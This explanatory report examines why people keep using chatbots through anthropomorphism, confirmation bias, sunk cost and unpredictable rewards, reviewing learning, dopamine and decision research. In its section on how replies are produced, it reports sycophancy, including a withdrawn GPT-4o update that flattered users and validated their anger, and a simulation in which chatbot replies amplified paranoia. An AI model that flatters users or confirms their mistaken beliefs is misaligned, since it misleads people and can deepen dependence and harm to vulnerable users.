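# Why People Keep Talking to Chatbots: Anthropomorphism, Confirmation Bias, Sunk Cost and the Dopamine Loop

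## What prolonged chatbot use is, and four explanations of it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and help with work and study. Companies market companion chatbots, such as Replika and those on Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. Many people use a chatbot for a few minutes at a time, but some begin with an ordinary task and end up talking to one for hours a day.

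Prolonged chatbot use is commonly blamed on four psychological mechanisms. People treat the chatbot as a person (anthropomorphism). They hear their own beliefs confirmed (confirmation bias). They do not want to abandon something they have put months into (the sunk cost effect). They also come back for unpredictable rewards, as slot machine players do (popularly called the "dopamine loop"). Researchers have run experiments on human-like chatbots and on agreeable ones, but the case for sunk cost and dopamine rests mostly on analogy with older research.

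### Heavy use and escalation

Heavy chatbot use is not necessarily a problem. A programmer may use a chatbot all day and stop at six without difficulty. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) accept that heavy use may remain purposeful and controlled. They reserve "problematic" for use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. Frequent use is also becoming more common. In polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, which Edelman describes in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

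In this report, engagement means how much a person uses a chatbot. Escalation means a rise in a person's engagement over time, beyond what they intended or the task needs.

Ines, an invented user, schedules deliveries for a furniture company. In January she asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet formula, then shows high engagement, using it all day for two weeks until the new schedule works. In March she asks how to word an email to her manager, and then what the manager's answer might mean. By September she talks to the chatbot every night about the manager and about a delivery firm she would like to start. She means to stop at eleven but stops at one. This is escalation, because no task needs those hours and she did not intend to spend them.

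The change in what Ines talks about may matter as much as the hours she spends chatting. Suh and colleagues asked 114 adults about their motives for using AI and measured problematic use a year later. Stronger motives of every kind predicted more problematic use. Use for emotional purposes, such as managing feelings, mainly explained this link, rather than frequency of use, even for people whose motives were practical.

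Researchers measure engagement in several ways, which do not always agree. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, counted messages to identify "power users", meaning anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's spoken mode on at least one day. An accompanying experiment measured minutes instead, because people may type several questions in one message but ask them one by one when speaking. Companies also track return visits. By April 2025, the share of people coming back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation. For companion chatbots, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) separates intensity of interaction from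 companionship use and self-disclosure. Only intensity at the start predicted who would still be using the chatbot at follow-up.

Averages are poor evidence of escalation because very long use is rare. According to OpenAI figures reported by Geo News in *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. In the experiment by Phang and colleagues, participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, or 140 minutes in all. Most aimed for roughly that minimum, but a few far exceeded it. Researchers also cannot detect a rise in use from a single total. They have to follow the same people over time, and few have done so for long.

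### How a chatbot produces a reply

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a huge amount of text. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves chance. If one word has a probability of 60% and another 30%, the second will sometimes be picked, and the rest of the reply will build on it. The same prompt can therefore produce a dull reply one time and a striking one the next.

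Within a conversation, the model works from the whole exchange so far, so what a user revealed earlier shapes later replies. Memory features extend this across conversations by storing details about the user and adding them to the text the model receives. Custom instructions let users describe themselves and the style of answer they want. When Ines asks in September whether to apply for another job, the reply can take account of the manager, the emails and the delivery firm without her mentioning them again.

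Training explains why such replies tend to be agreeable. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe two phases. The model first learns to predict the next token in its training text. Developers then adjust it toward replies that people rate highly, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, human raters score or compare replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If raters like agreement, the reward model learns to score agreeable replies higher.

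Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the facts do not warrant it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but they note that other researchers include emotional validation and excessive praise even when there is no factual error.

Their paper also shows how a modest preference among raters can grow during training. In an idealised version of the method, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), where β is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose that before this step a model would agree with a user's mistake half the time and correct it otherwise, and that the agreeing reply scores one point higher. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise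 from even to about 2.7 to 1, so the model agrees 73% of the time. With β = 2 and the same preference among raters, it agrees 88% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreeing replies score higher than correcting ones. They took factual questions and had the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting more strongly for high scores increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. So training on ratings pushes answers toward flattery on a substantial minority of questions where the user is wrong, but not on all of them.

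OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, fits this account. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its next major model, GPT-5, was less validating.

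### The four mechanisms

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities such as feelings, intentions or consciousness to something that is not human. Ines says good night to the chatbot. One evening she is about to close the window after a long reply, feels that this would be rude, and writes another message instead. She knows it is a program, but she keeps the conversation going because she still feels a social obligation.

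Confirmation bias is a person's tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. It is distinct from sycophancy, which is a trait of the chatbot. Suppose Ines suspects that her manager wants to push her out. She tells the chatbot about three emails that left her off the list, but not about the two meetings to which the manager invited her. The chatbot replies that the pattern does look deliberate, although there could be other reasons. The next day she remembers only that it looked deliberate. A candid friend might have asked about meetings, but a sycophantic chatbot is less likely to, and a conversation that keeps confirming her suspicion is pleasant to return to.

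The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of time, money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. In October Ines considers giving up the nightly conversations, and thinks that six months of evenings would then have been for nothing, but those evenings are gone whatever she does. A switching cost is the time, money or effort that a change would still require. If Ines moved to another chatbot, she would have to spend several hours explaining her job and her plans again, which is a sound reason to stay. An observer who sees only that she stays cannot tell whether the reason is sunk cost or switching cost.

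The last mechanism is reward on a variable-ratio schedule, where a reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions, as on a slot machine. Most of the replies Ines gets are ordinary, but now and then one describes her situation so exactly that she reads it twice. She cannot know which message will bring the next such reply, so she sends one more. The popular account adds the brain's dopamine system, in which some neurons signal the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a much-cited version of this account by the researchers Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon, who likened unpredictable replies to a slot machine. They examined the interfaces of eight chatbots and earlier work on addiction, but did not measure dopamine in people using chatbots. The analogy is also imperfect, because a slot machine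 usually pays nothing, while a good chatbot gives a useful answer most of the time. Variation in the wording of replies is not enough to make a variable-ratio schedule.

### The Hook model, and how the four might combine

The popular account usually ties reward and sunk cost together. One source for this is the Hook model of Nir Eyal, a writer who had worked in video gaming and advertising. *The Hooked Model*, an essay on his website Nir and Far, describes a cycle of four steps. First, a trigger prompts the user to act. The trigger is external at first, such as a notification, and later a feeling, such as boredom. Second, the user takes an action, which the designer has made as easy as possible. Third, the user gets a variable reward. Eyal gives the example of a fridge, which nobody keeps opening to see the light come on, but which people would keep opening if a different treat appeared each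 time. Fourth, the user invests time, data, effort, social capital or money, which improves the product for the next round. For Ines, the trigger is a bad day at work, the action is typing a sentence, the reward is the occasional striking reply, and the investment is everything she has told the chatbot about herself.

This is a design manual, not a tested theory. Eyal drew it from patterns he had noticed in his career, and his book *Hooked* is subtitled *How to Build Habit-Forming Products*. The essay's main example is the image-sharing site Pinterest, and the essay reports no experiment in which removing a step made people return less. Eyal's "investment" is also not quite a sunk cost, because it can make the next conversation better, which gives the user a real reason to come back. It becomes a sunk cost effect only when the user stays because of what they have already put in.

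With that correction, the four mechanisms might reinforce one another as follows. Agreement makes the chatbot seem like a friend who understands, so the user confides in it more. The chatbot can then give more personal replies, some of them strikingly apt, and the user keeps writing in the hope of another. The growing history makes it harder to leave, and more time brings more agreement. This is a hypothesis, and any link could fail. For example, familiarity might instead make the replies predictable and dull.

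Dohnány and colleagues propose a narrower loop, in which a user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies and the replies strengthen the beliefs. They simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a language model played the user and another played the chatbot, and found that paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No humans took part, so the result is much stronger evidence about how the model adapts to its input than about people.

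### What each kind of evidence can show about cause

Ines's story fits all four mechanisms, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as loneliness or her job getting worse in March. Older research on learning and decisions can show that people respond to unpredictable rewards, or that they are reluctant to give up what they have already paid for, but not whether a chatbot creates the same conditions. Formal models have a similar limit, because their conclusions about what an idealised user would come to believe apply to real users only as far as their assumptions do.

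Experiments come closest to showing cause because they assign people to treatments at random. A comparison group can also change how a result is interpreted. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 14 of 65 people (22%) who had talked to a companion chatbot as a daily task continued the activity after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 people (62%) who had played word games. Without the second figure, the first might look like evidence that a habit was forming.

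Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent. Because time spent was not assigned, the experiment does not show whether long use fostered dependence or dependence led to long use. OpenAI also tested several versions of its model on some of its users before the April 2025 release. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were more likely to return daily to the version that proved sycophantic. That version also differed in other ways, including its use of memory, so the extra visits may not all be due to flattery.

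Records of real conversations show what people did and in what order, without relying on their memory, but they rarely show why. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may prolong a conversation, or people who are already absorbed may both express romantic interest and keep talking.

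Escalation is hard to study without surveys because only users can say what they intended. But people describe themselves imperfectly, and questionnaires may miss what they mean. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 young adults. The 74 who called themselves dependent on chatbots did not, as a group, score as dependent on existing scales. Following people over time, as Suh and colleagues did, at least measures the motive before the outcome, though a third factor, such as a difficult year, could still cause both.

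Case reports give details that the other methods lack, such as what the person first asked, what the chatbot replied, and when the person began staying up later. They can prove that a course of events is possible and suggest what to test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. We cannot learn from such a count how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm, or how many of the nearly 50 would have fallen ill without a chatbot.

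## Evidence from learning research: unpredictable rewards and dopamine

The comparison between chatbots and slot machines rests on two older lines of research. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how the pattern of rewards affects how often an animal or a person acts. Neuroscientists have recorded the activity of dopamine neurons for about forty years. In the popular account, which combines the two, unpredictable replies release dopamine, and dopamine makes people send more messages. Almost all the evidence for either claim comes from studies that used food, juice, drugs or small sums of money as rewards.

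### Reinforcement schedules

Around 1930, the psychologist B. F. Skinner was training rats to press a bar for food pellets, which he made himself. When he ran low one Saturday, he stopped rewarding every press and rewarded only the first press after a minute had passed. To his surprise, the rats pressed more. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) reports the research that grew out of this discovery, including about a quarter of a billion responses, mostly from pigeons, in more than 70,000 hours of recordings.

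A reinforcement schedule is a rule for which actions earn a reward. Under continuous reinforcement, every action earns one. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a pigeon might get food after every tenth peck. On a variable-ratio schedule, it might get food after ten pecks on average, but the number could be two or twenty-five each time. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time, such as a minute, and the next peck collects it.

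Skinner called the variable-ratio schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems" in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022). He observed that a pathological gambler plays at a very high rate for a relatively slight net reward. In the Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 4*, he wrote that the schedule also affects people who invent, do research or compose music, whose persistence others usually attribute to dedication. Someone who keeps working at an unpredictable task is therefore not necessarily addicted to it.

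### Why behaviour persists when rewards stop

Animals and people rewarded only some of the time tend to keep going longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one explanation, in which someone used to occasional rewards needs more failures to learn that anything has changed. Suppose a machine pays out on 70% of plays. The chance of three losses in a row is 0.3³, or about 3%, so a player who sees them has good reason to suspect that the machine has stopped paying. If the machine pays out on only 30% of plays, ten losses in a row are about as unlikely.

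James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, tested the effect with a simulated slot machine. They randomly assigned 122 people to a machine that paid out on either 30% or 70% of plays, with a pause of either three or ten seconds between plays. Each play cost 3p, the average win was 20p, and players could skip any turn. Once a player had built up £10, the machine stopped paying without warning for 50 turns. People who had used the 30% machine persisted for longer once the payouts stopped, especially if they had had the ten-second pauses. But while the machine was still paying, people gambled for longer on the 70% machine.

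The popular account tends not to distinguish these two results. A chatbot normally keeps giving useful answers, so what people did while rewards continued is the better guide to ordinary use, and that favours the more reliable reward. Persistence after rewards stop matters more when a chatbot is no longer helping. A programmer might spend two hours asking for a fix that the model cannot find, or a user might keep trying to make the chatbot talk like a version that the company has withdrawn.

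Near misses on slot machines, such as two matching symbols with a third just out of line, may not keep gamblers playing, although many people believe they do. The experiments in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* failed to replicate this effect on persistence, as had several earlier ones. The near-miss effect is therefore a doubtful explanation for why people keep talking to a chatbot after an almost-right reply.

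### A learning rule, with numbers

Psychologists and computer scientists describe learning from rewards with a simple rule. Let V be the reward that a learner expects and r the reward that arrives. The reward prediction error is the difference between them:

error = r − V

The learner then moves V a fraction of the way toward what happened:

new V = V + α × error

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the rule to a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Later versions, including those that computer scientists use to train AI systems, extend it to rewards several steps ahead.

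Suppose every reply Ines gets is worth 1, she expects nothing at first, and α is 0.2. The first reply gives an error of 1, and V rises to 0.2. The second gives an error of 0.8, and V rises to 0.36. By the twentieth reply V is about 0.99 and the error is about 0.01, so the replies barely surprise her, even though they are worth as much as before.

Now suppose that half the replies are worth 1 and half are worth 0, in random order. V climbs to around 0.5 and stays near it. When V is exactly 0.5, a good reply gives an error of +0.5 and raises V to 0.6. If the next reply is poor, the error is −0.6 and V falls to 0.48. The errors stay at roughly half a point because Ines cannot learn to predict which kind of reply is coming.

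This continuing surprise makes the slot-machine account plausible, but once V has settled, the errors average zero for both chatbots. A learner who chose the option with the higher V would pick the reliable chatbot, whose V is 1, over the erratic one, whose V is 0.5. Even if the reliable chatbot's replies were worth only 0.5 each, the two would only tie. The rule alone therefore does not show that uncertainty is attractive.

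The claim could still hold if people learn more from pleasant surprises than from disappointments. If α were 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones, V for the erratic chatbot would settle near 0.75, so Ines would overrate it by 50%. She would choose it over a chatbot that reliably gave 0.6, but not over one whose every reply was worth 1. Whether people using chatbots learn this way is an empirical question. The claim could also hold if uncertainty is attractive in itself, which the rule leaves out.

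### What dopamine neurons signal

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that many dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error term in this rule. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55% to 80% of the neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived or when a cue signaled one. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived.

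Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning. A rat that already knows one cue predicts food learns little about a second cue presented with it, because the food is no longer a surprise. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats learned about the second cue.

These findings suggest that a reply should produce a burst of dopamine activity when it is better than the user expected and a dip when it is worse. A good reply that the user already expected should produce little response, so the findings do not support the common idea that every good reply delivers a "hit" of dopamine. The response should shift to whatever signals the answer, such as the sight of the app. Dips can look smaller than bursts because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* cautions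 that researchers must therefore count the whole duration of a dip to measure it properly. Someone who compared only how far firing rises and falls could wrongly conclude that unpredictable rewards produce a surplus of dopamine.

Dopamine neurons also signal things other than prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 experiment in which dopamine release rose steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected, which the standard theory does not predict. Other experiments found that dopamine contributes to learning even when there is no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think that neuroscientists may substantially revise the prediction-error framework or abandon it. Even a recording of dopamine in someone using a chatbot would therefore have more than one possible interpretation.

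### Does uncertainty itself attract?

A reward that either arrives or doesn't is most uncertain when its probability is 50%. If the reward is worth 1 and arrives with probability p, its variance, a standard measure of spread, is p × (1 − p). The variance is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.19 when p is 0.25 or 0.75, and zero when the outcome is certain.

Christopher Fiorillo and colleagues found dopamine neurons that respond to how uncertain a reward is. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* (Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment. Two macaques looked at pictures on a screen, each signalling a different probability of a drop of fruit juice two seconds later. When a picture appeared, most of the neurons fired a brief burst that grew with the probability of juice. At least a third also showed a separate, slower rise in activity during the two-second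 wait. This rise was strongest when the probability was 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty.

This result does not establish the slot-machine account, although advocates of that account often cite it. The monkeys made no choices, so the experiment could not show whether they would seek out uncertainty. They licked more in anticipation as the juice became more likely, and most when it was certain. Schultz and colleagues suggest that the slower signal may help the brain assess risk, and point out that many people are averse to risk. When people played a card game for imaginary money, activity in several brain regions showed a similar peak at even odds, but the scans measured blood oxygen, not dopamine.

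Studies of behaviour give more direct support. *What motivates gambling behavior?* reports that mammals and birds respond more vigorously to cues for food when the food is uncertain. They also tend to choose an uncertain supply over a certain one, sometimes even when it gives them less food overall. In people with a gambling disorder, dopamine activity during a gambling task was highest when winning and losing were equally likely. Uncertain rewards can therefore attract at least some animals and some people, but these findings don't show how strongly they would attract someone asking a chatbot for help with an email.

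### Wanting and liking

People sometimes keep pursuing something they no longer enjoy much. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) explains this by separating wanting, the urge to obtain a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The paper argues that dopamine drives wanting but not liking.

Early experiments on rats suggested that dopamine affects the pursuit of rewards more than the enjoyment of them. Researchers judged enjoyment by the rats' facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human infants do, and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats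 pursue food more, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease directly stimulate dopamine receptors, so their effects provide a kind of test in humans. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on these drugs may have strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also crave L-Dopa, another Parkinson's medicine, and take far more than their doctors prescribe, but they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

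According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive to drug cues, and this sensitivity can last for years. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines. In one ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The theory was devised for drugs, but Robinson and Berridge now think a similar process occurs in some people with behavioural addictions. Brain scans of compulsive gamblers show unusually strong responses to gambling cues.

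The theory has also been connected to unpredictable rewards. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by food half the time than to one that is followed by food every time. The best version of the dopamine account of chatbots is that an uncertain reward might make the cues for it more compelling without making the reward more pleasant.

This version at least predicts that Ines's urge to open the chatbot will grow between March and September, particularly when something reminds her of it, while her enjoyment stays flat or falls. If she uses it more because she enjoys it more, she does not fit the pattern. Researchers can test this without measuring dopamine by asking people about wanting and liking separately, as one trial of human-like chatbots has done.

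### Four features of chatbot interfaces

In a 2025 review, Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon inspected the interfaces of Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika. According to Iyer's summary, they identified four patterns that might encourage addiction: varying replies, the gradual display of text, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable answers. They did not measure how much anyone used the chatbots, so these are proposals about the effects of design, and research on learning supports some of them better than others.

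In the slot-machine comparison, a chatbot's varying replies correspond to the machine's unpredictable payouts. Shen and Yoon connect this variation with evidence that uncertain rewards increase dopamine release. That evidence applies only where replies differ in value to the user, not just in wording.

Five of the eight chatbots displayed their replies word by word, and two made the text fade in. Shen and Yoon compare this to the graphics on a slot machine, which come to signal a possible win. The comparison is reasonable, because a cue that only sometimes leads to a reward can be especially attractive, but word-by-word display also lets people start reading before the reply is complete. A company could test whether word-by-word display prolongs use by showing some users the same replies all at once and comparing how long each group stays.

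Some companion chatbots, including those on Character.AI, can start a conversation and email the user about it. Shen and Yoon argue that users may take this as a sign that the chatbot cares about them. These notifications resemble the external triggers in Eyal's Hook model. They are not part of a variable-ratio schedule, because they do not depend on how many messages a user has sent, and they could bring someone back even if every reply were equally good. Shen and Yoon recommend making them easy to turn off.

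The slot-machine comparison does not fit empathetic and agreeable answers well. If people enjoy agreement and a chatbot almost always agrees, the reward is predictable. Sycophancy may well increase use, but it would do so by making the average reply more pleasant, not by making replies harder to predict. A chatbot could also offer both kinds of reward, with warmth in every reply and real insight in a few. An experimenter would need to vary the two separately to know which one mattered.

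### Likes on social media

Social media is a closer comparison to chatbots than juice or food pellets, and researchers have tested reward learning there on a large scale. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. They adapted a model of rats pressing levers, in which an animal responds faster when its recent rate of reward is higher, because it would miss more reward by waiting. For about 70% of Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. When their estimated rate of likes was high, Instagram users waited about 18% less time before posting again, a difference of roughly eight hours.

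Popular posters may differ from others in many ways, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes on a site that imitated social media, and the researchers controlled the number of likes. Each post received 0–9 likes in one half of the session and 10–19 in the other. People took about 11% longer between posts when they were getting fewer likes.

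This is good evidence that social rewards can affect how often people post, but not that unpredictability does. Every whole number within each range was equally likely, so the spread was the same in both halves and only the average changed. Lindström and colleagues also did not measure brain activity, and they say their behavioural results cannot establish what happens in the brain.

In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that reward explains the heaviest use. They compared seven models of posting by 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with habit, defined as a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. Frequent posters relied more on habit, although the association was small. Further analysis suggested that they also adjusted less when a post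 got fewer likes than expected. Turner and colleagues found little evidence that users learn more from pleasant surprises than from disappointments, which would have supported the slot-machine account.

If chatbot use develops in the same way, someone may begin because the replies are rewarding and later open the chatbot every evening out of habit. The quality of the replies would then matter less to a long-standing user than to a new one. The comparison has limits, since posting is only one part of using social media, and likes come from other people at irregular times, while a chatbot always replies, and does so almost at once.

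### How far the slot-machine comparison holds

One objection to the unpredictable-reward explanation is that chatbots please their users reliably. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes users who get exactly what they want with little effort. By contrast, James and colleagues report that a three-reel mechanical slot machine pays out on about 9% of plays.

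A chatbot's reliability weakens the comparison with a slot machine but does not remove uncertainty. A machine that pays out 9% of the time and a chatbot that satisfies its user 91% of the time have the same variance, about 0.08, if all rewards are worth the same. They differ more in how people should react to failure. A gambler on the 9% machine has about a 15% chance of losing any given twenty plays in a row, so a long losing run is no reason to think the machine has changed. The chatbot would give two poor replies in a row less than 1% of the time, so its user should quickly notice if something is wrong.

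The reward schedule also depends on what the user is hoping for. If Ines wants a clear email, nearly every reply succeeds, so her reward is close to continuous. If she wants another strikingly apt reply about her own situation, perhaps one in twenty will do, and she can't predict which. This dependence on purpose is the strongest answer to the objection, and it would help to explain why escalation sometimes begins when a person's purpose changes. A researcher therefore can't identify the schedule from the text of the replies alone, and also has to find out which replies the user found rewarding.

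A user can also ask a chatbot to regenerate a reply, which is closer to pulling a lever. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of producing what the user wants, regardless of earlier attempts. The user will need five attempts on average, but about one time in nine, ten attempts won't be enough. This is a random-ratio schedule, the type of variable-ratio schedule used in gambling. It probably fits someone seeking the perfect turn in a role-play better than someone checking a fact. It may also fit the programmers who describe compulsive use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code).

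A gambler pays for each play and loses money on average, while a chatbot user usually pays by the month or nothing at all, and even an imperfect reply may be useful. A user can also improve the odds of a good reply by explaining the problem better, whereas skill doesn't improve the odds on a slot machine. The clearest product evidence so far, the extra daily visits to OpenAI's sycophantic test version, suggests, though not conclusively, that pleasant replies bring users back more than unpredictability does.

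None of these studies measured dopamine in people using a chatbot, or tested whether unpredictable replies make people use one more. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two chatbots with the same average quality, as rated by users. One would give consistent replies, and the other would mix excellent replies with poor ones. After a few weeks, the researchers would let everyone use their chatbot as much as they liked, then make both chatbots equally poor and measure how long people kept using them. If the dopamine loop explanation is right, people with the erratic chatbot should use it more before the quality drops. If they only take longer to give up afterward, the experiment would show the partial reinforcement extinction effect, but not that unpredictable replies cause escalating use.

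## Evidence from decision research: sunk costs and accumulated investment

Unpredictable rewards might explain why Ines sends one more message, but not why she is reluctant to stop when she thinks of six wasted months. Psychologists and economists have studied this reluctance since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about tickets, holidays and business projects. They have good evidence that past spending affects some decisions, but the effect is less consistent than people often assume.

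### Theatre tickets, ski trips and dinners

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, ran a field experiment at the Ohio University Theater. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket to pay either the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. The seller described the discounts as a promotion. Everyone had already decided to buy, so the groups should have been equally keen on the theatre. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who bought as couples and counted the other 54 people's ticket stubs after each play.

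Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Prices were assigned at random, which makes this better evidence than most, but the groups were small. Arkes and Blumer also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, neither discount group would have differed significantly from the full-price group. The $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one, although it left buyers with a much smaller sunk cost.

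If a chatbot subscription works like a season ticket, someone who pays for a year in advance should use it most in the first months. Their use should then decline, rather than escalate, as the payment becomes more distant.

Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine that they had bought two ski trips, $100 for Michigan and $50 for Wisconsin, and then found that both were on the same weekend. The students were told to assume that they would enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 chose Michigan. This is weak evidence of a sunk cost effect, because nearly as large a share (44 of 86) chose the $100 trip in another version, where students imagined they had won a free choice between the two. They had paid nothing, so they may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

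In a cleaner test, students imagined they had bought two identical frozen dinners, one for $3 on sale and one for $5, and had to throw one away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. Arkes and Blumer attribute the preference for the $5 dinner to people not wanting to seem wasteful, even to themselves. But because the dinners are identical, students give up nothing by choosing the $5 one. The result therefore shows that past spending can decide between equal options, not that it can outweigh a better alternative.

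### Failing projects

Using a ticket requires no further payment, but other decisions are about whether to put more into something unfinished. Research on such decisions usually starts with Barry Staw's 1976 experiment on escalating commitment. According to Arkes and Blumer's summary, business students who felt responsible for an earlier investment put more money into it if it had failed than if it had succeeded.

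Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

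Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect with an imaginary aircraft. Students played the president of a company that had nearly finished developing a radar-invisible plane when a competitor launched a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the research budget to finish the plane. In a second version, the company had not yet started the plane, and only 10 of 60 students would have spent $1 million on it. A third version raised the proposed budget to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 agreed.

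The gap between 85% and 17% is striking, but the choices were not equally attractive. Only students in the first group could get a finished plane for a tenth of its total cost. Someone might reasonably prefer that offer even while ignoring the money already spent.

When Arkes and Blumer asked other groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested said 41% on average and those who had not said 34%. Past spending may therefore make people more optimistic as well as more reluctant to stop. Someone who has spent weeks with a chatbot on a supposed mathematical discovery might similarly think the discovery more likely to be real, and so not feel that they were wasting time by continuing.

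### Why a past loss can make the next one feel smaller

Arkes and Blumer draw on an explanation by the economist Richard Thaler, which is based on prospect theory. In this theory of how people value gains and losses, each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Going from no loss to a $10 loss feels worse than going from a $100 loss to a $110 loss.

Suppose that losing x dollars causes √x units of displeasure. A football game would give someone 4 units of pleasure, but getting there means driving through a snowstorm, which is as bad as losing $16 and so causes 4 units of displeasure. With a free ticket, the person is indifferent between going and staying home, because 4 − 4 = 0.

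Now suppose the person paid $9 for the ticket. Staying at home means a loss of $9, which causes 3 units of pain. Going means a combined loss of $25, which causes 5 units of pain, but it also brings 4 units of pleasure, for a total of −1. Since −1 is better than −3, the person drives through the storm. The storm is as bad as before, but it adds only 2 units of pain instead of 4 because it comes on top of the loss from the ticket.

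This works only if the person lumps the ticket and the storm together as one loss. If they count the two separately, going and staying both come to −3, and the person is indifferent again. If Ines lumped her losses together in the same way, she would think that one more wasted evening hardly matters after so many.

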